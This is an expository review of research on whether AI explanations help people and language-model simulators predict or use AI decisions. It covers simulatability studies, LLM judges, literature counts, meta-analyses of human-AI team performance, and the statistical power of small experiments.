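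A cognitive model may be more useful for generating ideas. In virtual experiments, showing more features made predictions worse when there were no explanations and better when there were bars that showed direction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present such results as hypotheses to test with people. They also warn that experts may not use the same strategies as students and online workers. For example, a fraud analyst might compare an explanation with a kind of fraud that students don't know about.

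### Language models as predictors

A language model can take a prediction test with no training or fitting. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict how two small language models would answer yes-or-no questions on topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions and the small model's answers, with or without explanations. None of the four kinds of explanation tested improved GPT-4's predictions overall.

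A result like this could mean that the explanations were poor or that GPT-4 couldn't use them. Mills and colleagues therefore also gave it explanations known to be true, and its predictions improved. They found that their results broadly agreed with human evaluation, but the two disagreed often enough that they recommended using the test alongside human evaluation.

By 2026, the results looked better. In Mayne and colleagues' study, self-explanations from all 18 models improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These improvements were 11.0% to 36.5% of the largest possible gain, a share the study calls normalised simulatability gain. The average share ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes records.

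Roughly nine-tenths of this benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced some self-explanations with ones by a model from a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The gain was 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for self-explanations. The consistent difference suggests some self-knowledge.

Hong and Roth found something similar in June with questions about short passages. One model's step-by-step reasoning raised a judge's accuracy in predicting that model's answers by 24.0 points, and in predicting other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Much of the reasoning was evidently useful information about the passage, which would help a judge predict any competent reader's answers.

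Some self-explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, though all five predictors had expected it to continue. A person who suspected a preference for saving women might have guessed correctly, but no people took this test. Across the ten models with published figures, the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%.

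### Mistakes in ordinary conversations

*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, reached a less favourable result with material closer to everyday use. Its software searched models' responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

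To test models' explanations of their own behaviour, the researchers had another language model, called a simulator, read a conversation and judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as making a difference if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change was at most 15. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with the original models' explanations than with the conversation alone.

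The researchers suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different. Mayne and colleagues' models classified orderly records, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, while the models in the August study made mistakes or behaved oddly on open-ended prompts. This explanation is plausible, since a model asked about a diagnosis can mention the patient's age, but a model that doesn't notice its mistake can hardly explain what caused it. The August study also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so its results may not apply to most conversations.

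Training the models on verified findings did not solve the problem. Their new explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong, and the strong simulators already predicted well without them. Whether an explanation counts as helpful can therefore depend on which model is used as the simulator.

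### Judging electricity forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested written explanations of a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned SHAP scores into short texts. The same two models then acted as the readers, with no human participants, and made 2,730 judgments across five experiments.

The table shows accuracy and average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two rows come from one experiment, in which the researchers gave the forecaster implausible data for some weeks, such as very low recent use in winter.

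| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Confidence without text | Confidence with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same, in the experiment with placebic texts | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Judge a new forecast after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
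| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise a forecast from implausible data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

Lukassen and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy on any task. Small gains are still possible, because accuracy rose by three to five points in three of the first four rows and the confidence intervals were wide. The clearest effect was harmful, with the judges recognising only half as many of the unreliable forecasts with an explanation as without one, because the explanations described the implausible data as if nothing were wrong.

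The paper also concludes that the texts inflated confidence regardless of their content, but the evidence for this is thin. The texts significantly raised confidence in only one experiment, by 0.14 points. Placebic texts, which described a different week, raised it by 0.09 points (*p* = .051), and the experiment could not distinguish the two effects.

The judges may not have been very consistent either. The first two rows describe the same task with what seems to be the same information, but accuracy with text was 39.2% in one experiment and 47.9% in the other. That gap is larger than any benefit from the explanations. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more susceptible to fluent text than their judges were, but this is a guess that has not been tested with people.

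### When a model could stand in for people

A good substitute for human participants would agree with them on individual items, not just on average. If loan officers correctly predict a model's verdict on 60 of 100 applications and a simulator also gets 60 right, the officers and the simulator could give the same answer on as few as 20. In Hong and Roth's January study, model judges and volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

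People disagree with one another, so a model can reasonably be expected to match a person only about as well as another person does. GPT-4 met that standard when it predicted which of two replies a model would prefer. But people agreed so little on that task that GPT-4 could meet the standard without reliably predicting any one person's answer.

Developers who only want to choose between explanations may not need a substitute that agrees with people on every item, as long as it ranks the explanations as people do. SimEvals has some evidence of matching rankings, but from only three or four conditions per task. A stronger test would use many explanations and new tasks, and include explanations that people find helpful but the substitute does not.

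In studies of reliance, a substitute for human participants would also have to make the same errors they do. A bank that wants to know whether explanations lead its officers to accept bad loans needs a substitute that accepts the same bad loans for similar reasons. An officer may accept a recommendation because she is tired or because checking it isn't worth her time, while a language model may accept it because the text resembles good advice. The two could have the same error rate but respond very differently to a warning or a shorter explanation.

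A better model isn't necessarily a better substitute for a human participant. A simulator that already predicts 95% of a model's decisions can improve little with an explanation, while a bank officer who predicts 60% could improve a lot. A weaker simulator with the same 60% accuracy would have as much room to improve as the officer, but it might still get different cases wrong. A bank that uses a simulator to screen explanations should therefore also show its officers some of the rejected ones. Otherwise it would miss explanations that help people but not the simulator.

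## Reviews, meta-analyses and checks across measures

Researchers use simulators partly because experiments with people are slow and expensive. For the same reason, many researchers who propose a new way of explaining AI never test it with people.

### Counting the papers that involve people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* used Scopus, a large database of research papers. With a librarian's help, the researchers found 18,254 papers and preprints whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or something similar. They searched these for phrases such as "human experiment" or "user feedback", which left 253. After reading those, they set 16 aside as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

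That figure is almost certainly too low. The second search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would have been missed. The search would also have missed *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), whose abstract uses different words to describe an experiment with people. The researchers don't report checking how many such experiments were among the 18,001 papers they didn't read, but they point out that even if the true number were ten times as high, the share would be only 7%.

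They also cite three earlier reviews, which covered far fewer papers:

| Papers reviewed | Number | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| A 2017 workshop on explainable AI | 23 | None |
| Explainable reinforcement learning, 2021 | 25 | 8 |
| Leading AI conferences, 2023 | 300 | 1 in 5 |
| Scopus search, 2025 | 18,254 | 128 |

The one-in-five figure probably describes mainstream research better than 0.7% does, but it is still low for a field whose central claim is about what people understand.

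Some of the existing tests are also very weak. In some of the 128 papers, researchers only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable. In others, they compared the method with an explanation that contained grammatical errors. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't give the number of participants.

### Averaging the experiments

A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one average and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Since experiments use different tests, researchers first put the results on a common scale:

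effect size = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation of people's scores

Most meta-analyses report effects as Hedges' *g*, a standardized mean difference with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is fairly typical of these experiments, an effect of 0.5 means five more right answers in every 100.

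Two meta-analyses deal specifically with explanations. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found 393 records for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* but could use only nine articles. Haag (2026) used 27 for *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Both meta-analyses covered tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of answers, and left out experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations.

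Two other reviews cover people working with AI in general. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers on generative AI, read them and extracted the results, yielding 420 papers by late October 2026.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Effect size | 95% interval | Results combined |
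|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against AI without | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 11 |
| | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 68 |
| AI with explanations, against no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | 33 |
| | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 38 |
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 370 |
| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 1,955 |
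| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 370 |
| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 171 |

Only the first comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. With a standard deviation of 10 points, Haag's effect size of 0.09 is about one more correct decision in every 100. People do much better with an explained answer than with no AI, but nearly all of that gain seems to come from the AI's answer.

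Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded many participants afterwards. In the studies with a low risk, the effect was 0.05 and not significant (*p* = .38). In the four with a high risk, it was 0.28. Without those four, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (*p* = .06). So explanations may bring no average benefit, but a sizeable average loss looks unlikely, since the interval without those studies barely extends below zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

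The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could still have a meaningful benefit or harm.

Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis counts the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag's treats it as part of the AI's answer. Two of Schemmer and colleagues' 11 comparisons tested only confidence, and they made up a fifth of the total weight. Leaving them out and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the average only slightly, from 0.07 to about 0.09. Schemmer and colleagues' definition also excluded some data. In Bansal and colleagues' large experiment, every group that worked with the AI saw its confidence, so none counted as having an AI without explanations.

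### Do explanations help teams beat the AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone, and tested whether explanations from the AI changed the result. In the supplement, the effect was −0.25 with explanations (142 results) and −0.21 without (228 results). Negative values mean the combination did worse, and the difference between the two effects wasn't significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on which tasks people and AI share and how they divide the work.

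The comparison doesn't fully support this advice, because many of the results with and without explanations come from different experiments, with different tasks, people and AI systems. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Schemmer and colleagues, and Haag, avoid this problem by comparing groups within the same experiment. They also found little benefit, which supports the advice better than the 2024 result does.

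The 2026 meta-analysis, by contrast, found that people with AI improved more over people alone when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = .002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this exploratory because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. A *p*-value of .002 would still be significant after a strict correction for about 25 tests, so the result is probably not just luck. But the experiments could still differ in other ways. People gained most from AI when it was better than they were, so if the stronger AI systems gave explanations more often, explanations would look helpful even if nobody read them. The paper reports no matching result for whether people with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone, where explanations that exposed the AI's mistakes ought to help.

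The reported gains over people alone may also be too high. Smaller experiments showed larger effects in both the 2024 and 2026 data, which would happen if small experiments with disappointing results tended to go unpublished.

### When the measures pick different winners

A meta-analysis of accuracy can't show whether a cheaper test would have led researchers to the same conclusions. They need to apply several measures to the same explanations to find out.

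*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task, in which people predicted the AI's decision, with one in which they made a real decision. In the decision task, as Schemmer and colleagues describe it, people judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a threshold. They were right 46.5% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's answer and 74% when they also saw explanations.

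Some of the explanations were similar examples and others were rules. People trusted and preferred the rules, but the examples were better at helping them notice the AI's mistakes. A developer who chose by ratings would therefore have picked the type that was worse for catching errors. In Hase and Bansal's earlier study, students' ratings also didn't predict which explanations helped them.

Computed scores have done no better as a guide. Baer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between automatic scores for heatmaps and how accurately people and an AI classified images together. But people often succeeded even when the heatmap marked the wrong place, probably because they could recognise what was in the picture without it, so a better heatmap could not have helped them much.

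Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods using people's ratings, tasks that tested people's understanding, and automatic scores. Which method came out best depended on the kind of measure. With only three methods, this is weak evidence that any of the measures is bad. If the methods were equally good and which one came first on each measure were down to chance, the same method would come first on all three only one time in nine. Baer and colleagues note that in this kind of research, the methods often differed little in their automatic scores and also differed in how they looked, so it's hard to tell what people were responding to.

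Baer and colleagues' own heatmaps looked alike, and people predicted the AI less accurately with the worst ones than with the perfect ones. So faithfulness can matter to people, at least when the differences are large and people have no other information. This result doesn't show that a developer can rank two real methods by a small difference in score.

### Why 20 people per group is too few

Suppose explanations really do raise loan officers' accuracy by 5 percentage points, and officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. This is an effect of 0.5. A bank gives explanations to 20 officers and compares them with 20 who have none. Because officers differ, the gap between the two averages will vary from one experiment to the next, with a standard error of

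10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3.2 points

To count as significant, the gap has to be about twice the standard error, or 6.4 points, which is more than the true difference. The chance of getting a gap that large is

P(*Z* > (6.4 − 5) / 3.2) ≈ 0.33

where *Z* follows a standard normal distribution. This chance is called the experiment's power. The bank would miss a real, moderately large benefit two times out of three. When it did find one, it would overestimate it, because only gaps of 6.4 points or more would pass. It would need about 64 officers per group for a power of 80%. To detect an effect as small as Haag's 0.09, it would need more than 1,900 per group, which few banks could manage.

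Groups this small are common. Cohen and colleagues had 20 people per group when they found that explanations helped little with visual puzzles but a lot with LSAT questions. An effect as large as the LSAT one shows up even in small groups, but larger groups might have made the borderline result for error recovery on the puzzles clearer. In 4 of the 11 comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues combined, the groups with explanations had 15 people or fewer.

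The largest of those 11 effects, 1.36, comes from one of these groups. In an experiment on insulin doses, 15 people saw examples with the AI's advice. The meta-analysis compared them with 8 people from the control group, which it had split between two comparisons. Yet it summarizes the experiment as showing that explanations made no significant difference to performance.

Measuring many outcomes creates the opposite problem, a higher risk of false positives. If an explanation affects none of ten unrelated outcomes, a researcher who tests them all at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Preregistration makes this harder to hide, but it isn't yet routine. Haag rated a study as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan, because many fields don't expect one.

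The choice of participants may also affect the results. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) gained less from AI than other participants did. This may be because crowd workers are less attentive or because researchers give them different tasks. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two groups.

Missing details limit what anyone can check. Haag had to drop eight reports because they didn't give the spread of people's scores and their authors didn't reply to emails. Many of the remaining studies didn't explain how they had assigned people to groups, so anyone repeating them would have to guess at that part of the procedure.

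### What one number leaves out

Although the average effect is 0.07, explanations may help or hurt much more in a particular setting. Schemmer and colleagues give a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, of −0.59 to 0.74. In the bank's case, that could mean a loss of 6 points or a gain of 7.

An average effect near zero can combine a gain on one task with a loss on another, as it would in Alufaisan and Marusich's experiment. They used if-then rules to explain an AI's predictions in two tasks. In figures collected by Schemmer and colleagues, accuracy rose from 70% to 73% when people predicted incomes and fell from 63.9% to 60% when they predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Alufaisan and Marusich found no conclusive evidence that explanations had a meaningful effect, and people's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones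 didn't change significantly either. The difference between the tasks may be real, or some of it may be noise.

An average can also hide changes within a single experiment. In an experiment that Schemmer and colleagues include, people judged whether online comments were toxic, with the toxic passages highlighted. Accuracy hardly changed, but people flagged fewer harmless comments and missed more toxic ones. The highlights would therefore matter to a website's moderators if they considered one of these mistakes worse than the other.

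When people accept more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones, these changes in reliance can cancel out in the same way, and the net result depends on how accurate the AI was. Haag wanted to allow for the AI's accuracy but couldn't, because most studies either didn't report the necessary figures or varied too little. Therefore, none of these meta-analyses can show whether explanations help people doubt the AI when it is wrong.

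The common scale can also distort comparisons between experiments. A gain of 6 points in the meal experiment became an effect of 0.50, while a gain of 5 points from rules in the insulin experiment became 0.59, because people's scores were closer together. Scores tend to be closer together when everyone answers more questions, so a longer test can make the same improvement look like a larger effect.

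Some of the variation may come from whether people find out if they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given participants this feedback. They then compared people working with AI to the better of the two alone:

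| | Effect size with explanations | 95% interval | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

Feedback made no clear difference when people saw no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the outcomes how reliable the AI is. This is sensible because someone who sees a convincing reason followed by a wrong answer has grounds to be more careful next time.

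The evidence is still thin. The second row has only 24 results, its interval includes zero, and no experiment gave feedback to only some of its participants. The table also has 172 results with explanations, while the supplement to the 2024 meta-analysis lists 142 from the same data. In Marusich and colleagues' later experiment, everyone got feedback after each decision, but written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

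A bank could test the idea fairly cheaply by having officers practise on old applications, with the AI's advice and explanations, and telling only half of the officers which borrowers had repaid. It would have to use loans it had granted, so the officers would learn little about the good applicants whom the AI would have turned away.
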